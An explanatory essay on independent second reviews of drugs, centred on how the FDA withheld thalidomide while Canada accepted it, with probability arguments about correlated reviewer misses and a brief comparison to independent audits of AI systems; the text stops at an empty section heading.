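# Second national reviews of drugs and medical devices: what they caught, what they missed, and how AI oversight compares

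## What a drug review is and when two reviews are independent

In most countries, a company may not sell a new medicine until the drug regulator, a public body, has judged the evidence for it. The regulator in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In the European Union, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) does the scientific part of the review. Each regulator is responsible for its own territory, so several often examine the same drug, and they sometimes disagree. A second review is a regulator's own assessment of a product that another country has already assessed or allowed on sale. A famous example is thalidomide. The FDA refused it for inadequate evidence when it was already available in dozens of countries, about a year before researchers linked it to severe birth defects, according to *Frances Oldham Kelsey*, the FDA's short biography of the reviewer responsible.

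The protection a second review adds depends on how separate it is from the first. Agencies in different countries can make the same mistake for the same reason. The same question of independence applies to the outside bodies that have begun to check advanced AI systems.

### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

The company that applies to sell a drug, called the sponsor, runs the studies. As the FDA describes the process, the sponsor first tests the drug in animals, then submits a plan for testing it in people. Phase 1 studies typically involve 20 to 80 people, phase 2 studies a few dozen to about 300, and phase 3 studies several hundred to about 3,000. The sponsor then sends the regulator one large file, the dossier, covering the drug's chemistry, the animal tests and the human trials. The regulator's decision usually depends mostly on one or two of the human trials, called the pivotal trials.

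FDA staff have 60 days to decide whether the dossier is complete enough to review. If it is, chemists check what the drug contains and how the sponsor makes it, pharmacologists read the animal studies, and physicians and statisticians read the human trials. Each reviewer writes an evaluation, a supervisor in the same discipline goes over it, and a senior official decides whether to approve the drug, normally within 6 to 10 months of the FDA accepting the dossier, according to *Step 4*, the agency's guide to this stage. The FDA considers a drug safe if its benefits appear to outweigh its known risks. If the agency refuses approval, it sends the sponsor a "complete response letter" that sets out the problems. The sponsor can fix them and submit again, so a refusal today often only delays approval.

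Reviewers mostly read the data a company submits. "We don't actually test the drug when we review the company's data," the FDA told the public in 2002. Inspectors do visit the clinics that ran the trials, where they compare the sponsor's forms with patients' medical records and look for invented, altered or withheld data. These visits can expose false records but can't make up for missing studies.

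Within a single review, two members of the EMA's expert committee, from different countries and each with a team of assessors, evaluate the same dossier separately. Other members check their reasoning, and the full committee debates and votes. A major objection that the sponsor cannot resolve blocks the drug. Formally, the committee only recommends, and the European Commission makes the binding decision (Lau and Seifert, 2025, *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*).

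All of this is premarket approval, meaning a product can't be sold until the regulator has judged it. Registration is much weaker, because it only puts a product on an official list without judging its safety. The WHO also uses "registration" to mean full marketing authorisation, but the narrower sense is the relevant one for the 1950s. When thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957, sponsors only had to register their medicines, and a licensing system that required proof of safety and efficacy began in 1978, according to the *History* of the Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices (BfArM), Germany's present regulator.

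Post-market surveillance, the collection and study of harms after a product is on sale, exists because trials are small. Suppose a drug destroys the liver of one patient in 10,000. The chance that a trial of 3,000 people taking it includes no such case is 0.9999 to the power of 3,000, or about 74 percent, so even the most careful reader of the dossier will usually find nothing. The harm appears later, if at all, as a signal, which is a pattern in doctors' reports or health records suggesting that the drug may be responsible.

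### Four things that can be separate

One part of a drug review is the legal power to refuse approval. In 1957 West Germany had a register of medicines but no licensing procedure for new ones, so its officials could not block a drug by withholding approval, even if they had doubts about it.

Independence also depends on the evidence. Regulators in different countries usually work from the same trials, because the same sponsor supplies them. *Considering Global Development?* examined 58 products on which the FDA and the EMA had disagreed about granting a fast-track status for promising drugs, and used internal agency records to compare the data each agency had received. The data differed in only 7 cases. Researchers without access to such records have to infer whether the evidence was the same. *New drug submissions in Canada* compared the number of pivotal trials, their design and the patients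 enrolled, and classified the evidence that sponsors gave to three regulators as "similar", "different" or "unable to determine".

For the remaining 51 products, the two agencies had the same data but gave opposite answers, which illustrates separate standards and judgement. Not all the reasons were scientific. In 13 cases the agencies had different policies for their fast-track programmes, and in 4 cases patients in the two regions already had different treatments available, so the new drug would be a bigger advance in one region than in the other. The agencies also differ on full approvals, though less sharply. *FDA first to global follow-on* reports that, among cancer drugs the FDA had approved quickly, 19 of 28 later European approvals used the same pivotal trials as the FDA but departed from its analysis in at least one respect.

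The last factor is timing. In *FDA and EMA Approvals of New Breast Cancer Drugs*, the FDA decided first on 15 of 17 drugs, with a median lead of 363 days. A regulator that decides a year later can look at a year of patients' experience elsewhere, if someone has collected it.

Work on AI makes a similar division. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, score an audit of an AI system on who controls the auditor, which technical components the auditor and the system share, and whether anyone could have tampered with the evidence. The audit's grade is the lowest of the three scores. For drugs, that rule looks about right for legal power, since a regulator that cannot refuse or delay a product can do little about its doubts except publish them. It looks too strict for evidence, because a good reader can find a flaw in the same dossier everyone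 else has.

### What a second reviewer adds

Take two reviewers, A and B, who each miss 20 percent of dangerous drugs. If their misses are independent, meaning that A's miss tells you nothing about whether B will miss too, then both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent. That is the hopeful case. The general formula also covers reviewers who tend to miss the same drugs:

P(both miss) = p_A × p_B + ρ × √( p_A × (1 − p_A) × p_B × (1 − p_B) )

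Here p_A is the probability that A misses a dangerous drug, p_B is the same for B, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their misses. The correlation is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when A and B miss exactly the same drugs. The first term is the probability that both miss the drug if their misses are independent, and the second is the amount that correlation adds. *Default correlation*, a set of credit risk notes from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, uses the same formula for the probability that two borrowers both default.

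When both miss rates are 0.2, the square root is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. At a correlation of 0.5, the probability that both reviewers miss is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, or 12 percent.

| Correlation (ρ) | Dangerous drugs that both miss, per 100 | Of A's 20 misses, the number B catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 8 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 |

B is equally competent in every row, and only the overlap changes. When A and B are national regulators, a catch by B protects only B's country, at least until A takes notice.

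A correlation of 0.5 could arise as follows. Suppose that for one dangerous drug in nine, nobody ran the study that would have revealed the harm, so no reviewer can find it in the dossier. Each reviewer independently misses 10 percent of the remaining dangerous drugs. Each reviewer's overall miss rate is then 1/9 + 8/9 × 0.1, or 20 percent, and the joint miss rate is 1/9 + 8/9 × 0.01, or 12 percent, as in the middle row. A third reviewer of the same kind would lower the joint miss rate only to 11.2 percent, and no number of further reviewers could push it below 1/9. Ghanem and Al-Bander derive the same floor for AI auditors that share components with the system they audit. Correlated failure means that several reviewers miss the same problem for a shared reason, and reducing it takes a different kind of evidence rather than more reviewers.

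Reviewers who share nothing can still fail together, as software engineers found with separately written programs. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes the best-known test, in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program, written separately to a single specification, on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Eckhardt and Lee had proposed in 1985 that this happens because some inputs are harder than others for everyone. In their model, the probability of joint failure exceeds the independent figure by the variance of the difficulty across inputs.

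The same arithmetic works for drugs. Suppose four fifths of dangerous drugs are easy cases, and any reviewer misses 5 percent of the easy cases and 80 percent of the hard ones. The average miss rate is still 20 percent, but both reviewers will miss the same 13 percent of dangerous drugs, even if they have never spoken to each other.

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, systems that took the majority answer of three program versions were still about ten times as reliable on average as single versions, though some of these trios did worse than some single programs. Deliberately using different methods helps further, according to *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, which extends Eckhardt and Lee's model. For regulators, that would mean asking different questions about a drug, not just hiring different people to ask the usual ones.

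Correlations between real tests can be high. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence*, looked at patients who took the same bowel cancer test twice. One test caught 90 percent of cancers. Two independent tests would have caught 99 percent between them, and two tests with a correlation of 0.5 would have caught 94.5 percent. In fact, the second test found no cancer that the first had missed, and the correlation was 0.667. That figure is very rough because the sample included only ten cancers. The second test also raised a false alarm in 48 people without cancer whom the first had cleared, out of 1,299.

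### Agreement, refusal and the test for a catch

Concordance, the share of cases in which two regulators reach the same decision, does not measure independence, because two independent regulators can agree by both being right. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* defines dependence between two tests as agreement that differs from what chance alone would produce, and chance alone can produce a lot of agreement.

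Imagine 100 applications, of which 10 are for dangerous drugs. A and B each miss 20 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly refuse 5 percent of the good ones, and all their errors are independent. They will agree on about 88 of the 100, mainly because both correctly approve 81 good drugs. Now raise the correlation between their misses to 0.5. Concordance creeps up to about 90, while the number of dangerous drugs that both let through triples, from 0.4 to 1.2 per 100 applications. The figure that matters hardly shows in the one that is easy to count. (Unanimity inside a single agency is even less informative. The EMA's committee reaches consensus in 90 percent of cases, but it does so after its members have read each other's assessments and argued.)

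Disagreement misleads in the other direction. When one regulator refuses a drug that others have approved, it may have caught a danger, or it may have made a false rejection, which means refusing or delaying a product whose benefits outweigh its harms. In the independent version of the example, B refuses about six drugs that A approved, of which on average 1.6 are dangerous and 4.3 are good. Different assumptions would shift the proportions, but as long as most applications are for good drugs, even a fairly low rate of false rejection will mean that a large share of lone refusals are mistakes.

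A refusal counts as a catch only if it came before the harm was widely known, its grounds bore on that harm, and later evidence established that the harm was real. Without the condition on timing, a regulator would get credit for refusing a drug whose harm had already been reported in the first country. Without the condition on grounds, it would get credit for luck. For example, the FDA can hold up a drug because a factory is not ready for inspection. If that drug later turns out to damage the heart, the delay protected American patients, but the review did not detect the harm. Unless the harm is established, nobody can tell whether the refusal was a catch or a false rejection.

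The condition on grounds is the hard one to apply because it can be met to different degrees. A reviewer may name the exact injury, ask for a type of study that would have revealed it, or say only that the safety data are thin. The last is a weak catch, though it may still have been the right judgment on the evidence.

The test can also identify a catch only when another country allowed the drug and patients there were harmed. If every regulator refuses a dangerous drug, there are no injuries to confirm that they were right.

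## Which countries could refuse thalidomide, 1957 to 1962

Thalidomide harmed patients in the countries that sold it, but regulators could catch or miss the danger only where officials had to examine the drug. The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling it as a sleeping pill in October 1957, and companies eventually sold it in 46 countries under various names, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*. Some of those countries required an official to agree that the drug was safe before a company could sell it, while others required little more than a label and a price.

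### West Germany and Britain

Grünenthal sold thalidomide as Contergan, without a prescription, for 3.90 marks per 30 tablets. It was the most popular sleeping pill in West Germany from the spring of 1960, and about five million people there had taken it before it came off the market in November 1961, according to Großbölting and Lenhard-Schramm (2017), in *Contergan*.

The registration system that BfArM describes was legally uncertain. A 1943 ordinance regulated the manufacture of ready-made medicines, but after the war it was unclear how long it remained valid. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled on the dispute in 1959 (Kirk 1999, *Der Contergan-Fall*). Meanwhile, officials temporarily kept some legally doubtful permit rules because they expected parliament to pass a proper drug law. Großbölting and Lenhard-Schramm describe the result as a largely lawless space in which companies could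 bring products to market without effective control.

West German authorities could still require a prescription for a drug already on sale. North Rhine-Westphalia, Grünenthal's home state, did this for thalidomide in 1961, nearly four years after the launch.

A reviewer with the power to refuse thalidomide in 1957 would have had reasons to object. Grünenthal's researchers argued that the drug was extremely safe because huge doses did not kill their animals. But thalidomide barely dissolves in water, and they never measured how much of it reached the animals' blood, according to *The History of Thalidomide*. The animals may have survived because they absorbed so little. The clinical report that followed covered only 300 patients. None of this pointed to birth defects, so a refusal on these grounds would be a weak example of review catching a danger, but it would have kept the pill out of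 pharmacies until Grünenthal did more work.

British law gave officials no comparable power to refuse thalidomide. It controlled vaccines, insulin and some other products whose strength chemists could not easily measure, but not ordinary synthetic chemicals such as thalidomide. The Distillers Company started selling the drug as Distaval in 1958, and no British official had to judge its safety first, so it is wrong to say that Britain approved it.

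### The American 60-day rule

The United States had required a safety review of new drugs since 1938. In 1937, a company had dissolved a new antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent, and the mixture killed more than 100 people. Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required a company to file an application with evidence that a new drug was safe. The company did not have to show that the drug worked.

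The weak point was that an application took effect automatically on the 60th day after filing unless the FDA objected in writing before then. The agency could postpone the date to 180 days after filing if it needed more time. To refuse an application outright, it had to offer the company a hearing and then find, for example, that the safety tests were inadequate. An application that the FDA judged incomplete did not count as filed, so the company had to resubmit it, which started a new 60-day period.

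An overworked or indifferent reviewer could thus approve a drug by doing nothing. But a reviewer who objected had a strong position, because the burden was on the company to show that the drug was safe.

US law also let companies send unapproved drugs to doctors for testing with very little supervision, and Richardson-Merrell did this with thalidomide while its application for approval was pending.

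### Canada, the closest comparison

The same company sold the drug in Canada under the same brand name, Kevadon. Canada also reviewed new drugs. Since 1951 at the latest, manufacturers had to file a "new drug submission" before marketing one, according to the Federal Court of Appeal's *The Minister of Health and Celgene Inc* (2013). A drug counted as new if qualified experts did not generally recognise it as safe for its proposed use. Like the United States, Canada reviewed drugs only for safety.

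Merrell applied to the FDA in September 1960. Canada's Food and Drug Directorate accepted Kevadon on 22 November 1960, and prescription sales began on 1 April 1961. A year after Merrell's first filing, the FDA still had not received an application it considered complete, according to Scientific American's *Medical Sleuthing Identified the Dangers of Thalidomide*.

In Canada, the Directorate then accepted a second version of the drug, Talimol, on 11 October 1961, after the Montreal company Frank W. Horner filed its own submission, according to the Federal Court's *Celgene Inc. and The Minister of Health* (2012). This decision is harder to defend than the one on Kevadon because German medical journals had carried reports of nerve damage from thalidomide since May 1961. Grünenthal withdrew the drug about six weeks after the Directorate accepted Talimol.

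According to the Thalidomide Victims Association of Canada (TVAC) in *The Canadian Tragedy*, Canadian authorities in 1960 had the same information that the FDA had found insufficient. It came from Grünenthal by way of Merrell, apparently with no study by independent researchers, and TVAC adds that the Canadian authorities do not appear to have questioned it. If so, Canada and the United States are a nearly perfect pair for comparison, because they reached opposite decisions on the same evidence from the same sponsor.

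The evidence for that is limited. TVAC relies mainly on a 1989 report by a task force that the War Amputations of Canada had set up to win compensation for victims, and it hedges the point about unasked questions. The courts' histories of the drug give the dates of acceptance but not the contents of Merrell's file, the date it arrived or any questions that officials sent back. Canada probably judged much the same evidence as the FDA, but less strictly. It is unclear whether its reviewers asked for more and accepted a poor answer, or never asked.

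For comparison, when the American company Celgene applied in 2009 to sell thalidomide in Canada as a cancer drug, it sent 180 volumes of data, including studies of harm to reproduction and development. Officials took almost 15 months to approve the drug, after Celgene had answered hundreds of questions.

That application also led two courts to consider whether Canada had already approved thalidomide. Celgene wanted temporary protection from generic competitors, which Canada grants only for ingredients it has not approved before. It argued that the decisions of 1960 and 1961 should not count because officials had looked only at safety and had later withdrawn their approval. The Federal Court agreed, but the Federal Court of Appeal reversed that decision by two judges to one, so the old approvals counted.

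From late 1959, about a year before the Directorate accepted Kevadon, Merrell gave samples to Canadian doctors whom it called clinical investigators. TVAC says no Canadian authority had authorised or checked this. In both countries the law controlled pharmacy sales much more tightly than samples given out by doctors. TVAC counts 17 recognised victims in the United States, where samples were the only domestic supply, and more than 100 survivors in Canada. Since the United States had about ten times as many people, the Canadian toll per head was more than 50 times higher. The two figures count slightly different things, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap.

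### East Germany

East Germany's central expert committee is often said to have examined thalidomide and refused it. The committee was in a position to do this. It had a legal basis from 1949, and its clinicians, pharmacologists, pharmacists and industry representatives advised the health ministry on which drugs to register, according to Retzar (2013), *Documentation and assessment of adverse drug reactions*. But that conference abstract is about side effects in general and does not mention thalidomide.

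The drug's absence from East Germany is better supported. The German broadcaster DW reports that East Germany had not approved Contergan and that thalidomide births there were virtually non-existent. This does not show that East Germany refused the drug. A country can lack a drug because its experts rejected it, because nobody applied, or because a planned economy did not want to spend Western currency on a sleeping pill. Großbölting and Lenhard-Schramm note that the drug also did not reach the market in France or the rest of the Eastern bloc, so its absence was not rare.

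East Germany escaped the thalidomide disaster, but the sources for its committee's refusal of the drug are weak. There is no good evidence of the committee's reasons either, so nobody can say whether it caught a problem with the drug or why the country escaped. Minutes of the committee's discussion or a letter to an applicant could settle the matter.

### How many approvals were real

| Country | What a company needed before selling a new drug | What happened to thalidomide |
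|---|---|---|
| West Germany | A permit under stopgap rules of doubtful legality | On sale from October 1957 |
| Britain | Nothing, for an ordinary chemical drug | On sale from 1958 |
| Canada | Official acceptance of a file on safety | Accepted in November 1960 and October 1961 |
| United States | An application on safety, effective after 60 days unless the FDA objected | Never approved in this period |
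| East Germany | Registration by the ministry, with advice from an expert committee | Never on sale, grounds undocumented |

Of the three countries in the table that sold the drug, only Canada had a working review, which failed to stop it. Britain had no review. West Germany's case is closer to Britain's, because whatever document its officials issued was not a judgement that the drug was safe.

This count covers only a few of the 46 countries, and Canada was probably not the only one whose reviewers let the drug through. Sweden and Norway had been examining proprietary medicines before sale since the interwar years, and thalidomide went on sale in both. So the claim that "European regulators approved thalidomide" is partly true of Scandinavia, but it is wrong about Britain and West Germany. West Germany alone had about half of all the affected children.

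Comparing the United States with West Germany or Britain shows the value of having any review with the power to refuse. That effect is large, but it reveals almost nothing about the value of a *second* review, since no earlier review had that power. Only a comparison with a country like Canada, whose regulator also had the power to refuse and saw similar evidence, can show what separate judgement adds. One such pair is weak support for a general rule.

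### The laws that followed

The United States, which had kept thalidomide off the market, was among the quickest to tighten its drug law. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, mainly over prices, but his bill was in trouble until the thalidomide story reached the American public in the summer of 1962. Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments that October. Companies now had to prove with well-controlled trials that a drug worked, as well as that it was safe. The amendments also gave the FDA more control over drugs still being tested and ended automatic approval, under which a company could sell a drug if the agency failed to object in time.

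Canada followed in December 1962, when Parliament banned the sale of thalidomide and LSD and allowed companies to distribute samples only under prescribed conditions, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Thalidomide in Canada*. The government then rewrote its drug regulations and for the first time required evidence that a new drug worked. Canada could already refuse a new drug, so the reform mostly raised the standard of evidence and restricted samples.

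Britain had no existing drug review to build on, and it began with a voluntary one. The government set up the Committee on Safety of Drugs in 1963, and from the start of 1964 companies agreed not to test or market a new drug without its clearance. The committee could not legally stop a company that ignored it. The Medicines Act of 1968 replaced this arrangement with compulsory licences, which took effect in 1971, some thirteen years after thalidomide went on sale in Britain as Distaval.

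The Bundestag passed West Germany's first drug law in May 1961, before the public learned in late November of thalidomide's suspected link to birth defects. Officials had been planning a law since 1950, and the government sent out its bill in July 1958. Many accounts nevertheless treat the law as another response to the disaster. Kirk rejects this, and the pharmacy historian Christoph Friedrich concedes the point in his foreword to the book, although a textbook he co-wrote had made the same mistake. The law took effect on 1 August 1961 but didn't stop the drug, because it still provided for registration rather than a judgement of safety.

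The federal government at first refused to amend its new law, but gave way to public pressure in 1963, while also resisting demands for special financial help for the victims. Großbölting and Lenhard-Schramm think that pressure did more to bring about the 1964 amendment than any official conviction that the rules were inadequate.

The real change in West Germany came with the Drug Law of 1976. Members of parliament often cited Contergan while drafting it. The licensing system it created began in 1978, just over twenty years after pharmacies began selling Contergan without a prescription.

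## How the FDA reviewed thalidomide

From September 1960 to March 1962, the FDA repeatedly told thalidomide's sponsor, the William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati, that its application was incomplete. Merrell eventually withdrew the application, so the FDA never formally refused it. *Autobiographical Reflections*, by Frances Kelsey, the medical officer who handled the file, gives the fullest account of the reviewers' reasoning. The FDA's history office compiled it from interviews and talks she gave between 1974 and 1993. Some of her memories were thirty years old by then, and she often says she is unsure of a detail.

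### Three reviewers and their objections

Kelsey joined the FDA in August 1960. Merrell filed its thalidomide application on 12 September, according to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*. It was the second application she received, and her supervisors thought a sleeping pill would be an easy start for a newcomer. The file had four volumes, each about as thick as a city phone book. Applications had grown to 150 or 200 volumes by the time she told the story.

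Kelsey read the studies in patients, Lee Geismar reviewed the chemistry, and Jiro Oyama reviewed the animal tests. They belonged to three separate units, with Oyama in another building, and Kelsey thought they were "not much of a team". A gap in any part of the file made the whole application incomplete, so any one of them could hold the drug back, and all three found gaps.

The human studies bothered Kelsey most. Merrell had sent reports from about thirty doctors, and most of them read like testimonials, vouching for the drug without records that a reader could check. Merrell's claims went well beyond what these reports could support. The FDA's summary stresses the lack of data on chronic toxicity, meaning harm from taking the drug for a long time, which is a serious gap for a pill that people might take every night. Kelsey also showed part of the submission to her husband Ellis, a pharmacologist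 at the National Institutes of Health, who called one section "meaningless pseudoscientific jargon", according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*.

On 6 January 1961, Merrell still hadn't resolved Geismar's questions about the chemistry. Geismar had trained in Germany and could read the German reports, and she found mistakes in Merrell's translations. Kelsey did not know whether the mistakes mattered. They were a fair reason to send the file back, but nothing in them suggested that the drug was dangerous.

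The animal tests looked good at first. Researchers at the time usually gave groups of animals single doses of various sizes to find the dose that would kill half of them. Merrell claimed that thalidomide had no lethal dose, and Ellis Kelsey remarked that this was true of no other substance. Oyama raised a doubt that also applies to Grünenthal's own tests, that the animals might have absorbed very little of the drug. Frances Kelsey was also puzzled that this sedative did not put animals to sleep, and she wondered how else its effects in people might differ, according to Time's *The Thalidomide Disaster* (1962).

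None of these objections concerned birth defects. The FDA based all of them on a close reading of the sponsor's dossier and needed no evidence that other countries lacked.

### Sixty days at a time

An application took effect automatically on the 60th day unless the FDA objected, so staff sent reviewers a reminder on day 59. Kelsey had heard that an application once took effect by mistake despite the reminders. According to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*, her first letter to Merrell went out on 10 November 1960, the 59th day after filing. Canada accepted the drug twelve days later.

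Kelsey's letter declared the application incomplete and listed its deficiencies, including the lack of work on long-term safety. When Merrell sent more material, the 60-day review period restarted and the three reviewers examined the application again.

Scientific American presents this as a loophole that Kelsey learned from her friend Barbara Moulton, who had recently testified to the Senate about the FDA's failings. Kelsey describes it as ordinary practice and says the chemists taught new medical officers how to write such letters and cite the right sections of the law. Moulton may well have advised her too. But the practice looks more like an established routine than a secret, because the agency had the reminder system and expected reviewers, as a matter of fair play, to list all their objections at once rather than save one for the next deadline.

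UChicago Medicine counts four such rejections, with a fifth attempt by Merrell under way when the news came from Germany at the end of November 1961, 444 days after the first filing. If each of the five reviews took no more than 60 days, they took at most 300 of those days, and Merrell spent the rest preparing its answers.

Merrell's contact with the FDA was Joseph Murray, a bacteriologist. In mid-December 1960 he and a colleague brought new data to Washington, but it did not persuade Kelsey. In January he complained to her superiors and asked for a different reviewer. *Frances Oldham Kelsey, Thalidomide and the Quest for Good Science* (Warsh, 2018) reports that Merrell had five tons of thalidomide in American warehouses. Kelsey told *Life* magazine in 1962 that company representatives sometimes telephoned three times a week. Murray explained that sedatives sold best at Christmas. Merrell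 had already missed Christmas 1960 and looked likely to miss the next one.

In her later account, Kelsey is milder about all this and says it was natural for companies to push. At the time, though, she wrote a memo warning that a reviewer under such pressure might give in rather than quit. She later said that an experienced bureaucrat would not have written it. She also thought Merrell's file was so poor because thalidomide was already selling well in Europe, so approval looked like a formality and the company may not have bothered to recruit the best investigators. If she was right, the drug's success in Europe weakened the evidence that the FDA received.

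### The letter in the British Medical Journal

Kelsey learned of the first actual harm in late January or early February 1961, while browsing the British Medical Journal of 31 December 1960. The issue had arrived late, probably because of a mail strike. It contained a letter from a Scottish doctor, Leslie Florence, titled "Is Thalidomide to Blame?"

Florence described four patients who had taken thalidomide for a long time. They had tingling, first in the feet and then in the hands, along with cold extremities, leg cramps at night and sometimes unsteadiness. They improved when they stopped taking it, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*. Florence had taken the drug himself and noticed similar effects, and he wrote to the journal after the company told him the drug could not be responsible, according to Med-Chi's *Dr Alexander Leslie Florence*.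 The nerve damage from this condition, called peripheral neuritis, can be permanent.

This seemed to Kelsey an odd side effect for a simple sleeping pill. The FDA wrote to Merrell asking for more information and more proof of safety. Murray phoned several times that February without mentioning Florence's letter. On 23 February Kelsey asked him about it directly, and he admitted he had seen it.

About a week before that call, Murray had written urgently to Distillers, the British seller, to ask what it knew. Distillers had known for two years. Scientific American reports that Florence contacted the company in February 1959 and that its labels carried warnings by August 1960. Merrell filed its American application the following month. The British label already carried a warning about a side effect that Merrell had not disclosed to the FDA.

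Kelsey suspected that Merrell had known earlier than it admitted, and thought that if it hadn't, its information-gathering was very poor. The FDA investigated whether the company had been negligent on this point but could not establish that it had. Murray's urgent letter to Distillers is consistent with him, at least, having only just found out, though it does not excuse his silence on the phone.

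Murray then went to Europe and reported back that the nerve damage was not particularly serious. He said poor diet or a lack of vitamins might be the cause, since the damage was more common in some regions than in others. Kelsey never saw that explanation in the medical literature. The FDA asked Murray for documentation and told him to question every American investigator who had kept patients on thalidomide for a long time. Kelsey believed that this uncovered several more cases of neuritis.

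In April 1961 Merrell argued instead that people could kill themselves with barbiturates, the standard sleeping pills of the time, but apparently not with thalidomide. Kelsey saw some truth in this, because many people who take an overdose hope that somebody will find them in time. The benefit was real, and this was probably Merrell's best argument, but she did not think it outweighed what nobody yet knew about the drug.

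In May she wrote to Murray that the burden of proving the drug safe lay with the applicant, and that he had apparently known of the nerve damage in England without forthrightly disclosing it. (UChicago Medicine dates the letter 5 May, while Kelsey gives 25 May.) Murray phoned her superior, Ralph Smith, called the letter "somewhat libelous" and asked whether the agency might reconsider it. Smith backed her. She had a practical reason to insist on an answer before approval. Withdrawing an approval was a tedious procedure, so a problem would have been much harder to act on if it surfaced even a day after approval.

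### The question about pregnancy

The nerve damage led the reviewers to ask whether thalidomide could also harm unborn children. If three or four months of the drug could injure an adult's nerves, a woman who took it throughout pregnancy might expose her child to it for up to nine months.

FDA doctors were already concerned that drugs could harm infants and fetuses, and the agency's paediatricians were drafting safety guidelines covering both. The antibiotic chloramphenicol had proved especially toxic to very small babies, whose livers could not process it as an adult's could. Hormones given to prevent miscarriage had partly masculinised some baby girls. During the Second World War, Kelsey had found that pregnant rabbits broke down the malaria drug quinine less easily than other rabbits, and that their embryos could not break it down at all, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Woman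 Who Stood Between America and a Generation of 'Thalidomide Babies'*.

Merrell knew of no problem in pregnancy, but its only study of pregnant women had tested the drug late in pregnancy, to make them more comfortable. The FDA considered that period too short. Nobody at the agency knew yet that thalidomide does its characteristic damage early in pregnancy. Even a flawless study of the final months would have missed that damage.

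Merrell was unwilling to run another study but offered to print a warning on the label that women should not take the drug in pregnancy because its effects were unknown. In early September 1961 the company brought its clinical investigators to a conference with the FDA. Kelsey expected an ordeal, because a sponsor picks people who will support it. But when somebody asked whether thalidomide was safe in pregnancy, the criticism of the agency stopped, because everyone could see that there were no data. The FDA asked for case histories of women who had taken the drug throughout pregnancy.

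That request was the closest the review came to the harm thalidomide actually caused. Kelsey acknowledges that the reviewers were not thinking of missing limbs and that they worried more about nerve damage than about the pregnancy question. Even so, they were asking for the right kind of evidence, and Merrell may have been able to get some of it. FDA records show that one of the company's own clinical investigators had delivered deformed babies.

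Murray replied that any problem would already have come to light in Europe, given how many people had used the drug there. At about the same time, a German investigator, H. Weicker, was making a similar mistake about the United States. He wrote to American medical centres to ask whether they had seen more of the limb defects that were appearing in Germany. Only one had, in Cincinnati, Merrell's home city. Weicker believed that thalidomide was on sale all over the United States, an impression that Grünenthal's letters had encouraged. He reasoned that if the drug were the cause, American doctors would be seeing many more cases, so he dismissed the Cincinnati ones. There were few American cases mainly because the FDA was still withholding approval.

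On 30 November 1961 Murray phoned Kelsey to say that Grünenthal was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link to birth defects, reported by the paediatrician Widukind Lenz. Kelsey says that she was very surprised, and that the FDA's objections had been "on theoretical grounds" and rested largely on the lack of evidence that the drug was safe. Morton Mintz, the Washington Post reporter who made her famous in July 1962, likewise wrote that hers was not a story of "inspired prophesies".

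Merrell stopped its American trials but left the application open for another three months. Kelsey says that any such report brings a period of doubt, and that the medical journals had carried only short notes on the deformities until about February 1962. Merrell hoped that the link was false. It formally withdrew the application on 8 March 1962, and she recalls that it asked to continue three types of study, one of them in cancer, where it saw no hazard. She did not think the FDA had requested the withdrawal.

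### What the review did not stop

Americans were taking thalidomide throughout the review. Merrell had begun giving it to doctors in 1959, according to *The True Story of Thalidomide in the US*, an account published by American survivors. The FDA knew only of the thirty or forty investigators Merrell had named, but more than 1,000 doctors had received the drug. Time reported 1,231 in 1962, and UChicago Medicine gives 1,267.

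According to Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, these doctors received over 2.5 million tablets and gave them to approximately 20,000 patients, at least 207 of whom were pregnant. The FDA historian John Swann told Smithsonian magazine that over 600 were pregnant. Neither source explains the difference, which is large enough to affect any estimate of how many children the drug harmed.

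Very little of this was research. Merrell's salesmen told doctors that the drug would soon be on the market and that they need not worry much about keeping records. FDA staff concluded in an internal memo of October 1962 that the salesmen's manual showed a "sample promotion scheme" rather than a genuine investigation. Many patients did not know the drug was unapproved, and some of their doctors did not fully understand this either. After Senator Jacob Javits raised the issue, Congress added a rule to the 1962 amendments requiring patients' consent before they received an unapproved drug in a trial.

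The FDA might have found out sooner if Kelsey had worded a 1961 request to Merrell more broadly. She asked the company to question its investigators about nerve damage, but only those who had kept patients on the drug for, as she recalled, about four months. She later realized that this wording had given Merrell an excuse to leave out the others.

The same gap made the first American warning nearly useless. According to Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?*, on 5 December 1961 Merrell sent a letter about the reports from Germany to only 37 doctors. These were the doctors named in the application, and the FDA assumed that no others had the drug. It began to suspect otherwise in March 1962, when Merrell mentioned a later letter to everyone who had received thalidomide.

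On 6 April Kelsey and her colleague John Nestor drove to Baltimore to see Helen Taussig, a children's heart specialist at Johns Hopkins University. Taussig had just spent about six weeks investigating the German cases, and her photographs and case histories convinced them that the drug was to blame. On 11 April the FDA asked Merrell for a complete list of doctors, and received it on 25 April. Inspectors then set out to visit every doctor on the list, collect the remaining tablets and ask about pregnant patients. Merrell told the FDA's commissioner on 20 July that its own recall was complete.

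132 days passed between Murray's phone call about Germany and the FDA's request for the full list, and another 100 before Merrell reported that it had recalled the drug. During those months, some women were in early pregnancy, when a few tablets could cause birth defects. The FDA had enough power over sales to keep thalidomide out of every American pharmacy, but it had hardly any information about samples and was slow to ask for it once it had reason to worry.

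### Counting the American victims

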